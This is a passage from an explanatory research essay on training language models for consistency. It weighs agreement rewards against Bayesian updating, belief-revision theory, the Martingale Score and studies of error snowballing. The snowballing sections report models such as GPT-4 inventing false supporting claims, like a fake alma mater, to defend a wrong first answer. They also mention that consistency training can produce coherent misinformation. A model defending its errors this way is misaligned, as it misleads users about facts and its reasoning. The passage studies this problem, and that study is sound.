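G grows as the true set of answers becomes less probable under the pretrained model. Suppose there are 1,000 verified labels and δ is 0.05. If the model gives the true set a probability of about one in a thousand (10 bits), the guaranteed accuracy is 77%. If the true set takes 100 bits to encode, the guarantee drops to 36%. With no verified labels, the formula guarantees nothing, and Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture for that case, not a proof. So the theory supports the claim that coherence leads to truth to the extent that the pretrained model already gives the true set a high probability.

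### Settling a contradiction by probability

When two answers clash, training for coherence requires a way to choose which one to give up. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used probability to choose. In their method, the model starts with a seed statement, which it may have written itself, and writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts. It then separately estimates how likely each statement, including the seed, is to be true. The method considers every combination of true and false verdicts on the statements, discards those that break a logical relation, and scores each combination by multiplying the probabilities of its verdicts. It then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring combination that remains.

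Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to its earlier claim that 221 is prime, and 0.95 to the claim that 13 × 17 = 221.

| 221 is prime | 13 × 17 = 221 | Score | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | No |
| False | True | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | Yes |

Without the logical rule, the model would keep both claims, since that combination has the highest score, 0.57. The rule excludes it, and the highest-scoring combination left rejects the claim that 221 is prime. The model made that claim first and gave it a probability above 0.5, but it gave the multiplication a higher one. The order of the claims does not affect the calculation. In general, if the earlier claim has probability p and a contradicting claim has probability q, with q above 0.5, the earlier claim is kept only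 if p(1 − q) > (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p > q.

Akyürek and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B, using seeds generated by the model. Its accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%, but only to 77.5% without the step that enforces consistency. Training on just the seeds that the model rated as likely to be true gave 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from training the model on its more confident judgements, and some from enforcing consistency.

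They also measured consistency and truth separately, on 250 pairs of similar claims of which one was true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The untrained model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs and judged both correctly in 36.8%. With the full method, these figures were 19.2% and 49.6%. A version that generated only contradictions was more consistent than the full method, accepting both claims in 12.0% of pairs. But it judged both correctly in 47.6%, no more than the version trained on seeds alone, which accepted both in 20.4%.

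### When a false set of answers is just as coherent

The argument that truth is easiest to keep consistent fails when a false set of answers is equally consistent, which logic alone often allows. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests for it, and the reverse of each. A statement and its reverse must get different labels. A model can satisfy this rule by labelling the first two statements true and their reverses false, or by doing the opposite. The pretrained model's existing concept of harmlessness favours the first set of labels.

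If the model lacks the concept a developer has in mind, nothing favours the right set of answers. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

A rival concept can be worse than a missing one, because the model can label answers consistently by the rival concept instead. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Labels that follow the character's opinion are just as predictable from one another as labels that follow the mathematics. The methods they tested did worse when the remark was present. Given a set of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt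 asked about factual correctness.

A model can also generate plausible support for a false premise. Deductive Closure Training has a second mode for updating a model, in which the developer fixes a seed statement as true and the model learns what follows from it. For example, from the seed that country music originated in the United Kingdom, the paper's method generated the statement that the UK is famous for country music. When trained only on ten invented facts, the model answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences consistently with those facts, compared with 41.7% under the best version of the method. This is useful when the new facts are true, but Akyürek and colleagues warn that the same technique could produce logically consistent misinformation. An agreement reward resembles this mode, with the model's own earlier answer in place of the trusted fact.

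The most coherent set of answers doesn't always contain the most right answers, even when the probabilities are accurate. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a person has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries with probability 0.3. Otherwise the person has mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of the four combinations has probability 0.175. Guessing mayonnaise for both is most coherent and gets 0.6 guesses right on average. Guessing mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries is less coherent but gets 0.7 right.

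Confident errors are a more serious problem. If the model had given 0.97 to the claim that 221 is prime, the method would have rejected the multiplication, because 0.97 × 0.05 is greater than 0.03 × 0.95. Asking more questions can help. Suppose the model also gives 0.9 to the claim that 221 is divisible by 17. Keeping "prime" then scores 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.005, and dropping it scores 0.03 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.026, so the method now drops the error. But the calculation treats the multiplication and the divisibility claim as independent evidence, although the second follows from the first. It would also treat several false statements that stem from one misconception as independent, which could just as easily lead the method to keep an error.

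The result also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers when it makes its estimates. Akyürek and colleagues have it judge each statement separately. In a conversation, the model can see that it has already called 221 prime, and Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing an earlier answer often led models to repeat it. If seeing that answer raised the model's estimate from 0.6 to 0.97, the procedure would keep the claim it dropped in a fresh context and reject the multiplication instead.

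## The case for rewarding justified change instead of agreement

Whether a model should become more confident on seeing its own earlier answer is a question about rational belief, which statisticians and philosophers studied long before language models existed. The case for rewarding justified change takes its standard from their work. A developer who accepts this case would reward a model for changing its confidence as much as the new evidence warrants, which may mean dropping the earlier answer or not changing its confidence at all.

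### Consistency at one time and over time

Philosophers distinguish between beliefs that fit together at one moment and beliefs that fit together over time. The paper *Don’t Stop Believing* describes the traditional view as requiring both. On this view, a thinker's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability and fit the evidence at any moment, and must change over time by "retaining old certainties and conditioning on new evidence".

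Neither demand requires a thinker to give the same answer twice. Christensen (2000) points out in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality* that it isn't irrational to believe a claim at one time and its opposite at another. A model that first answers that 221 is prime, then multiplies 13 by 17 and answers that it isn't, holds no contradictory beliefs at the end. The line-to-line score still penalizes the change because it compares statements from different moments as if the model had made them at the same time.

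### How far new evidence should move a belief

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives the credence that a thinker should have in an answer after seeing some evidence:

p(answer | evidence) = p(answer) × p(evidence | answer) / p(evidence).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in its answer to a yes-or-no question. It then consults a source that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the source disagrees. If the model's answer is right, the source had a 20% chance of disagreeing. If it is wrong, the chance was 80%. The new credence is

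(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37.

The other answer now has a credence of 0.63, so the model should switch. An agreement bonus of 0.3 would prevent the switch, because keeping the old answer would have an expected reward of 0.37 + 0.3 = 0.67, compared with 0.63 for switching. Over many such questions, a model that follows Bayes' rule is right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that always keeps its first answer.

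The same rule also determines when a model should keep its answer. If the source were right only 60% of the time, its disagreement would lower the credence to 0.61, and the model should keep its answer. If a user writes "are you sure?" after every answer, the question is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so the credence stays at 0.7. If a user objects to 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection is evidence and lowers the credence to 0.54. Lee's experiment challenged every answer, so the challenge carried no information, and the small model's gains presumably came from thinking again.

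The weak point of this standard is that somebody has to supply the 80% figure. A developer who can't check a model's answers may not know how far to trust the sources that contradict them. But developers can often measure a source's reliability on questions with known answers, and researchers have already trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

Bayes' rule also constrains what a thinker can expect before the source speaks. The model in the example should expect a disagreement with probability 0.38 and an agreement with probability 0.62. An agreement would raise its credence to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, is

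0.38 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70,

which is where the model started. Statisticians call this the martingale property: the credence that a thinker expects to have later, on average, equals the credence the thinker has now. If the model expected to be more confident after hearing from the source, it would already have a reason to be more confident.

The property concerns only the average. It allows large changes, and a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. In the example, a rise is more likely than a fall but smaller (0.20 against 0.33).

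Entrenchment measurably breaks the property. Suppose the model gives an agreement its full weight but treats a disagreement as if it came from a source that is right only 60% of the time. Its credence will rise to 0.90 after an agreement or fall to 0.61 after a disagreement, for an average of 0.79, whereas under Bayes' rule the average would stay at 0.70. Anyone who knew about this habit could predict, before the source responded, that the model's credence would rise on average.

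### Which beliefs to give up

Bayes' rule works on degrees of belief. A separate theory deals with claims that a thinker simply accepts, and with what else must go when one of them turns out to be false. It takes the name AGM from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents a thinker's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. Three operations change the set:

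- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and whatever then follows.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the set consistent. It first removes the negation of p and then adds p, so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose a model believes that 221 is prime and that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. Together these beliefs imply that 13 × 17 is not 221. When the model multiplies 13 by 17 and gets 221, it has to give up at least one of the two beliefs. AGM theorists want a thinker to lose as few beliefs as possible, which rules out giving up both but allows giving up either one.

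Gärdenfors proposed settling such choices by ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", which here means how useful they are in inquiry, not a tendency to stick with earlier beliefs. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the model should keep the definition of a prime and drop the claim about 221. The order in which the model stated the two beliefs doesn't affect the ranking, just as it didn't affect the outcome when Akyürek and colleagues settled contradictions by probability.

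AGM's preference for small changes doesn't support agreement rewards, because AGM always accepts the new sentence and removes old ones that conflict with it, while an agreement reward favors the old answer. But a model that applied AGM's rule of always accepting the new sentence, known as Success, to everything a user asserted would give in every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the basic requirements on revision, and some later theories let a thinker reject the new sentence. AGM is therefore most useful for working out the consequences of a claim that the model already has good reason to accept.

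Under Recovery, another disputed requirement, removing a belief and then adding it back should restore the beliefs that were lost with it. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. They later learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would bring back the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, but the only reason for that belief was the novel, and having held it before is no reason to hold it again.

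### What a thinker owes an earlier self

Philosophers disagree about how generally this holds. The traditional rule for changing credences over time is conditionalization, which says that after learning E, a thinker should have the same credence in H that they previously had in H supposing E. In the worked example, the model's credence in its answer was 0.37 supposing the source would disagree, so its credence should be 0.37 once the source has disagreed. The model can therefore change its answer while keeping the same conditional credence.

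In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a companion principle about future opinions, called Reflection. If P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ the same person's credence later, it requires that

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n.

Someone who learns that they will be optimistic about their health after opening their test results should be optimistic already. Averaging over the possible values of n gives the martingale property.

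Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* describes cases where Reflection fails. A person who expects to feel able to drive after an evening's drinking shouldn't conclude now that they will be able to. A person eating cereal shouldn't doubt that they are eating it merely because they will have forgotten this breakfast in ten years. The principle needs an exception for future selves who will be irrational or will have lost evidence. Likewise, if twenty turns of flattery would persuade a model that the Earth is flat, that prospect gives it no reason to doubt the Earth's shape on the first turn.

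The best-known argument for both principles is the diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts at different times and that together guarantee a loss. Hedden's numbers fit a person who clings to an earlier answer. The person thinks it 50% likely that a checker will disagree, and 75% likely that the answer is wrong if the checker does. But when the checker disagrees, the person moves only to 65%. A bookmaker can then offer three bets, each of which looks fair to the person at the time:

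| | Checker disagrees, answer wrong | Checker disagrees, answer right | Checker agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, before the check | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2, before the check | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, after a disagreement | −$35 | +$65 | – |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The person loses $5 whatever happens, and an extra cent for accepting each offer is enough to make every one of them attractive.

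Hedden replies that two people could lose money in the same way if one took the first two bets and the other took the third. Their opinions would differ and the result would be bad for both, but neither would be irrational. The argument works only if one person at two times must meet a standard that two people need not meet, which is the point in dispute. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended Reflection without relying on Dutch books.

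Hedden holds that what a person should believe depends on their present state of mind, including the evidence they now have. Earlier opinions matter only in the way that other people's opinions do. Hedden can still fault a physicist who switches between four interpretations of quantum mechanics in a day without learning anything, because on this view a body of evidence supports only one state of opinion, and at most one of the four can have fitted it. A person who responds correctly to unchanged evidence will therefore keep the same opinion. Hedden only briefly defends the premise that evidence supports a single state of opinion. If it permits several, a person could switch between them without breaking any of Hedden's rules about belief.

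Christensen reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a device that finds a disagreement about fish between its user and another person, then replaces the user's belief with the other person's. It is rational to use the device with a professional ichthyologist and irrational to use it with someone who knows less than the user. If the two are equally well informed, Christensen thinks it makes no difference. If agreeing with one's earlier beliefs had value in itself, it would break that tie in favour of keeping them. An agreement bonus does more than break ties, since it can reward a model for keeping its old answer when another is more likely to be correct.

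Christensen accepts that people can have practical reasons to stick with a belief, for instance while finding their way out of a burning building. A developer might also want a model to stop reconsidering its plan halfway through a task. That would be a reason to reward the model for sticking to its plan, but not to treat its consistency as evidence that the plan is right.

The strongest challenge to Hedden's view comes from lost evidence. A biased person might forget all the evidence against a favourite theory and then lose the bias too. Hedden accepts that believing the theory can then be rational on the remaining evidence, and calls the loss unfortunate. *Don't Stop Believing* starts from the premise that people should respect the evidence they have already received. A developer has good reason to side with it here. If a system shortens a long conversation and drops the passage that exposed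 a mistake, the model may be reasonable to repeat the mistake, but the system has still failed because it should have kept that evidence.

Other philosophers take positions in between. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that there is no general rational pressure to be coherent over time, but argue that there is some in particular cases. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle to account for forgetting. None of these positions supports rewarding a repeated answer regardless of the evidence, because even conditionalization, the strictest, requires a thinker to drop an answer when the evidence turns against it.

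### When an earlier answer is itself evidence

An earlier answer deserves weight when the reasoning behind it is no longer available. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States but can't remember how he learned it. He has good reason to think he formed the belief reliably, since he went to school, read newspapers and had family connections with India. The belief is all that remains of his evidence, so discarding the belief would also discard the evidence.

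A model can be in the same position. Suppose it reached an answer through a long calculation of a kind that is right 90% of the time, and the conversation keeps the answer but not the working. Later, judging the question at a glance, the model would give that answer a credence of only 0.4. If the glance and the calculation tend to go wrong independently, the combined credence is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86,

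and the model should keep its answer.

But if the model still has the working behind its earlier answer and has already taken it into account, giving that answer separate weight counts the same evidence twice. Hedden illustrates this with testimony. If Alice reports something and then Bob does too, Bob's report adds less once we learn that he heard it from Alice.

Double counting can be enough to turn a correction into doubling down. Suppose the evidence in the conversation supports a credence of 0.7 in an answer. The model reads its own earlier "yes" and treats it as a second source that is right 70% of the time, which raises its credence to 0.84. Doing this again would raise it to 0.93. Now suppose a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees. Without double counting, the model's credence would drop to 0.37. After one round of double counting, it drops only to 0.58, and the model shows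 choice-supportive bias by keeping an answer it should have dropped.

A reward that compares only the two answers treats both situations alike. To tell them apart, a developer would have to check what remained in the model's context when it gave the second answer.

### A score for entrenchment

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require correct answers. They record a model's belief at the start and end of a stretch of reasoning, as a number from 0 to 1, and repeat this over many questions. They then fit a straight line:

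change in belief = β₁ × first belief + β₀ + error.

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. If the first belief doesn't help predict the change, the slope is 0. A positive slope means beliefs that start higher tend to rise more, or fall less, than those that start lower. For example, at a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start at 0.8 and 0.4 end up 0.44 apart on average, up from 0.40. The constant β₀ captures any shift that affects all the beliefs equally.

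They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of problem:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict future events;
- contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of a view;
- decisions on whether to accept papers submitted to an AI conference, given the abstract and the reviews.

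The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated with a copy of themselves. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in the text. Its ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who rated small samples.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These are averages per reasoning step, so the effect can build up. Telling models to think critically hardly helped, with an average over all setups of 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. But when models debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from 0.

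All three negative chain-of-thought scores came from paper decisions in which the model was prompted to stick to its first opinion. This fits poorly with the interpretation, because a measure of entrenchment should presumably have gone up there.

In forecasting, He and colleagues could also check accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Setups with Martingale Scores further from 0 had worse Brier scores. In the chain-of-thought setups, the trend ran from slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0 to worse than 0.25 at 0.04. The researchers did not find this link for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy a standard of truth.

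The link between the score and forecasting errors is some evidence that the score measures more than a quirk of wording. But it comes from comparing different combinations of models, prompts and reasoning methods, so it can't show that entrenchment caused the errors, even after adjusting for several of these factors. The models also received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so the experiment tests whether they argue themselves towards their opening opinion, not how they would respond to a source that contradicts it.

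### Testing the score

Errors in measuring the first belief push the score down. Suppose the judge happens to rate a model's first belief too high. The later rating will probably be lower, even if the model's opinion hasn't changed, so a high first rating predicts a fall. For a perfectly rational model whose first and last ratings have unrelated errors, the expected slope is

−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true first beliefs + variance of the errors).

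If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.1, the slope is −0.01 / 0.05, or −0.2, so a rational model would appear to over-react badly. These errors can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and correcting for them would make those scores larger.

Hesitant openings have the opposite effect. Suppose a model's opinions never change, but each step of its reasoning states them a little more firmly, moving them a tenth further from 0.5. An opinion first expressed as 0.70 becomes 0.72, and 0.30 becomes 0.28. The Martingale Score is then 0.1, about the average for contested opinions. He and colleagues would count this as a change in belief, because they define belief as what the text expresses, but the model may be dropping a polite hedge rather than defending an opinion.

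Even a model that follows Bayes' rule can get a positive score if it starts out underconfident. The martingale property holds for the changes a model expects, whereas the regression uses the changes that occur. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in answers that are right 90% of the time. The source that is right 80% of the time will agree with the model in 74% of cases, more often than it expects, and the model's credence will average 0.76 afterwards. Similarly, a credence of 0.3 in answers that are right 10% of the time will average 0.24. The slope of the change in credence against the starting credence is 0.32, although the model has handled all the evidence correctly and has become more accurate.

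In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified and corrected for the bias from measurement error. They had five leading models choose experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets, see the results and choose again. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option was to belong to the best candidate. The corrected scores were negative at every step, which means the models moved too far towards the new data. This held whether the prompt gave full chemical names or removed all chemical content.

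A second measure supported the same conclusion. It compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian, the two should be equal on average. In the worked example, the expected squared change in credence is 0.067, and uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), also falls by an average of 0.067, from 0.21 to 0.143. In the experiments, the models' beliefs moved more than their loss of uncertainty could account for, especially after the first results.

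Akke and colleagues gave models a stream of data, while He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without new evidence. The findings are therefore compatible, since models may become more convinced of an opinion when reasoning alone and still over-react to new data. Training a model to change its mind more often could help with the first problem but make the second worse.

He and colleagues suggest that developers could turn the Martingale Score into a training objective. Used alone, it would have a serious gap, because a model that doubles down every time would get the ideal score of exactly 0. Such a model never changes any belief, so its change is 0 on every question. It would also pass the second test, since its beliefs don't move and its uncertainty doesn't fall.

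To close the gap, the reward must depend on the truth or on a source whose reliability is known. A developer who knows the right answers can grade the model's final credence with the Brier score, where lower is better. In the worked example, a model that stays at 0.70 after the source disagrees has an expected score of 0.34, while one that moves to 0.37 has an expected score of 0.23. A developer who knows only how reliable the source is can instead base the reward on how close the model's new credence is to the one Bayes' rule gives.

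### When nothing new has arrived

Agreement is the right standard when a model answers the same question twice without learning anything in between. The model has no new reason to change its answer, so a bonus for agreement can't block a justified change. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had two small open models give a long sequence of one-letter answers to the same multiple-choice question, and recorded the probability of each option before every new answer. The models could see their earlier answers, but those came from their own probabilities and added no information about the question, so any systematic shift in the probabilities was a fault.

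On a test of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Estimates from these sequences of answers picked the right option for only 50.0% of the questions, compared with 78.0% when the model answered once in the normal way. Accuracy returned to 78.0% when the prompt also included five answers that the model had given separately, which Kim and colleagues call seed answers.

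Training with a self-consistency loss then removed the drift. During training, the model continues the sequence several times to estimate its later probabilities. The loss measures how far its probabilities at one point differ from those up to six answers later. The later probabilities stay fixed in each update, so training moves the earlier ones towards them. An agreement reward that starts from a stored first answer instead moves later answers towards the first.

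Drift fell sharply on all three sets of questions. The training did little harm to accuracy, which was 78.0% on the common-sense test with one seed answer in the prompt and 77.0% with five. The gap between confidence and accuracy often shrank, but not always. With five seed answers, the average gap on the common-sense test was 0.067, compared with 0.107 for the original model answering once. On a set of science questions, the gap with one seed answer was 0.194, compared with 0.125. Kim and colleagues state that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

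Agreement is the right target here because the models gave single letters and had no room to reason between answers. A model that can think again may find a mistake, as it does when it multiplies 13 by 17, and finding one is a reason to change its answer even though nobody has told it anything new.

The loss also permits one form of doubling down, because it compares averages. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3, picks one at random with those probabilities, and is then certain of its pick. The average probability of A after the first answer is still 0.7 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0), so the loss detects no drift. Yet in three cases out of ten, the model is now certain of the option it had thought less likely. To penalise this, a loss would have to compare the model's probabilities before and after each individual answer.

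## Do models compound their own errors?

Most of the evidence since 2023 suggests that one mistake by a model tends to lead to more, although the strongest reasoning models show little of this tendency. An agreement reward would therefore probably strengthen an existing fault. If models usually noticed their mistakes and dropped them, the reward would have to train that habit away.

### False claims in support of a wrong answer

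To study hallucination snowballing, Zhang and colleagues put three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4:

- Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The right answer was always no.
- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from this city to that one? The right answer was always no.

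Supporting a wrong answer therefore required a specific false claim, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that was not on the list.

GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%, before giving any explanation. Zhang and colleagues think models learned this order from people, who usually give the answer first. But a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do only a limited amount of computation before each word. Theoretical results suggest that this isn't enough to tell whether a large number is prime or to trace a route through a large network of flights. The model therefore gives an answer before working it out, and that answer remains in its input while it writes the explanation.

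The researchers then took the supporting claim from each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. In one case, GPT-4 had answered that a senator from New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania, naming John P. Hale. It wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and later went to Pennsylvania's law school. When asked separately whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered no and named Bowdoin.

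| Questions | Model | Wrong when answering first | False claims rejected in a new session | Wrong when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 64.1% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

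On average across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but its counts, 98 of 153, give the 64.1% shown here.) Zhang and colleagues count only these rejected claims as snowballing, because a model that accepts the claim again in a new session may lack the knowledge to reject it.

A model that tended to answer "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes about primes, because calling a prime "not prime" and rejecting a false factor both take that answer. This tendency can't explain the results for the other two sets, where the model had to answer "yes" at first and "no" in the new session.

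Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering, and their error rates fell steeply. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and in 55 of them the error snowballed, with the model making a claim it rejected when asked separately. Reasoning first mostly prevented the initial mistake but did little to help the model recover from one.

Changing how the models picked their words hardly helped. In the main tests, they always picked the most likely next word. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, left GPT-4's average error rate almost unchanged, at 81.7% compared with 83.4%. Zhang and colleagues thought that beam search, which develops several possible continuations at once, might do better, but OpenAI's interface didn't support it. They also suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by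 an admission of error and then a correct solution, a sequence that an agreement reward would discourage.

The models had better information than their explanations used, which matters for agreement rewards. A reward based on consistency within the conversation would favor the claim about Hale's law school because it fits the "yes" before it. Comparing the claim with GPT-4's answer in the new session would reveal the contradiction. Snowballing is therefore a reason to avoid rewarding consistency within a conversation and to compare answers from separate conversations instead.

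### Mistakes that make other mistakes likelier

Early mistakes can also lead to later ones that don't support them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. They then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If "alarm", "coach" and "doubt" stand for 88, −31 and −64, the right totals are 88, 57 and −7. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

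A long task can fail even if no mistake causes another. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per turn, that chance drops to one half after 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues therefore measured whether accuracy on each turn stayed constant. To avoid counting an inherited error twice, they scored a turn as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that wrote 58 after "coach" would be right to write −6 after "doubt".

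Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which could have been due to the length of the conversation or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with a fully correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its own earlier mistakes.

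Larger models handled length better, but self-conditioning affected them more. One possible reason is that larger models are better at continuing patterns in their input, including a history full of wrong totals.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks used up the space available for the conversation, and accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved. They often got the check wrong, sometimes by making new arithmetic mistakes.

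Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, and shorter histories helped more. But a running total is an unusually easy case for this method, because the next answer depends only on the last total and the new number. In an ordinary conversation, cutting the history may remove the evidence needed to notice a mistake.

There are signs of the same problem in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are judgements based on reading the records, and an agent can repeat a bad action for other reasons.

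A later experiment tested how long a single planted error lasts. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, process a ledger one record at a time and number each line. Without interference, the model made no numbering error in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, though it could in principle have recounted the records. When every later message stated the last valid count, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

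Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count the lines after the planted error as right, because each adds one to the line before. So this experiment shows that an error can persist, but not that it causes new ones. The model also had instructions to keep a count, and Serval leaves open whether the model treated the previous number as correct, applied a rule of adding one or continued a visible pattern.

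Irrelevant text could also cause the first error. When Serval put a block of unrelated prose and codes before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs of 400 steps. In a separate test of 200 steps, 15 of 20 runs failed with such blocks, but none failed when an exact reminder of the count followed each block. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 returned to the true count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later lost it again. The reminders came from a program that always had the right count, and developers who use agreement rewards because they can't check the answers have no such program.

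### Snowballing in longer answers

*HALoGEN* (2025) reused the senator and flight questions in a broader hallucination benchmark. Other researchers have recently looked for snowballing in the kinds of answers people usually ask for. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) split long answers into individual claims, checked whether evidence supported each one, and compared what came after supported and unsupported claims.

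In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in larger models. But larger models also make fewer unsupported claims. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. A mistake therefore reduces the larger model's accuracy more, but the larger model is still more accurate afterwards.

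A difficult topic could produce several false claims in a row without one causing the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. Difficulty could still explain it, because a single answer can move from an easy part of a topic to a hard one. In another experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims. The result suggests that something in the text between claims helps errors spread, though the stronger model may also have steered the weaker one towards true statements.

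The model's uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim but halved within about one word, so it gave little warning. Semantic entropy, a separate measure of how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary, was around 30% lower for unsupported claims that followed another than for the first in a run. Using the model's confidence to settle contradictions, as Akyürek and colleagues did, is therefore a problem if that confidence is measured in the middle of a run of unsupported claims.

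Models from late 2025 also repeat false references across a conversation. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others, and required sources for factual claims about law, medicine and research. Hallucination rates in these fields rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the false references from the first turn came up again. In coding, the rate fell because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one part of it. Question difficulty clearly affects these rates, so the rise in the other fields doesn't by itself show that earlier errors cause later ones. The repeated references are more direct evidence of that.

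### Does reasoning first remove the problem?

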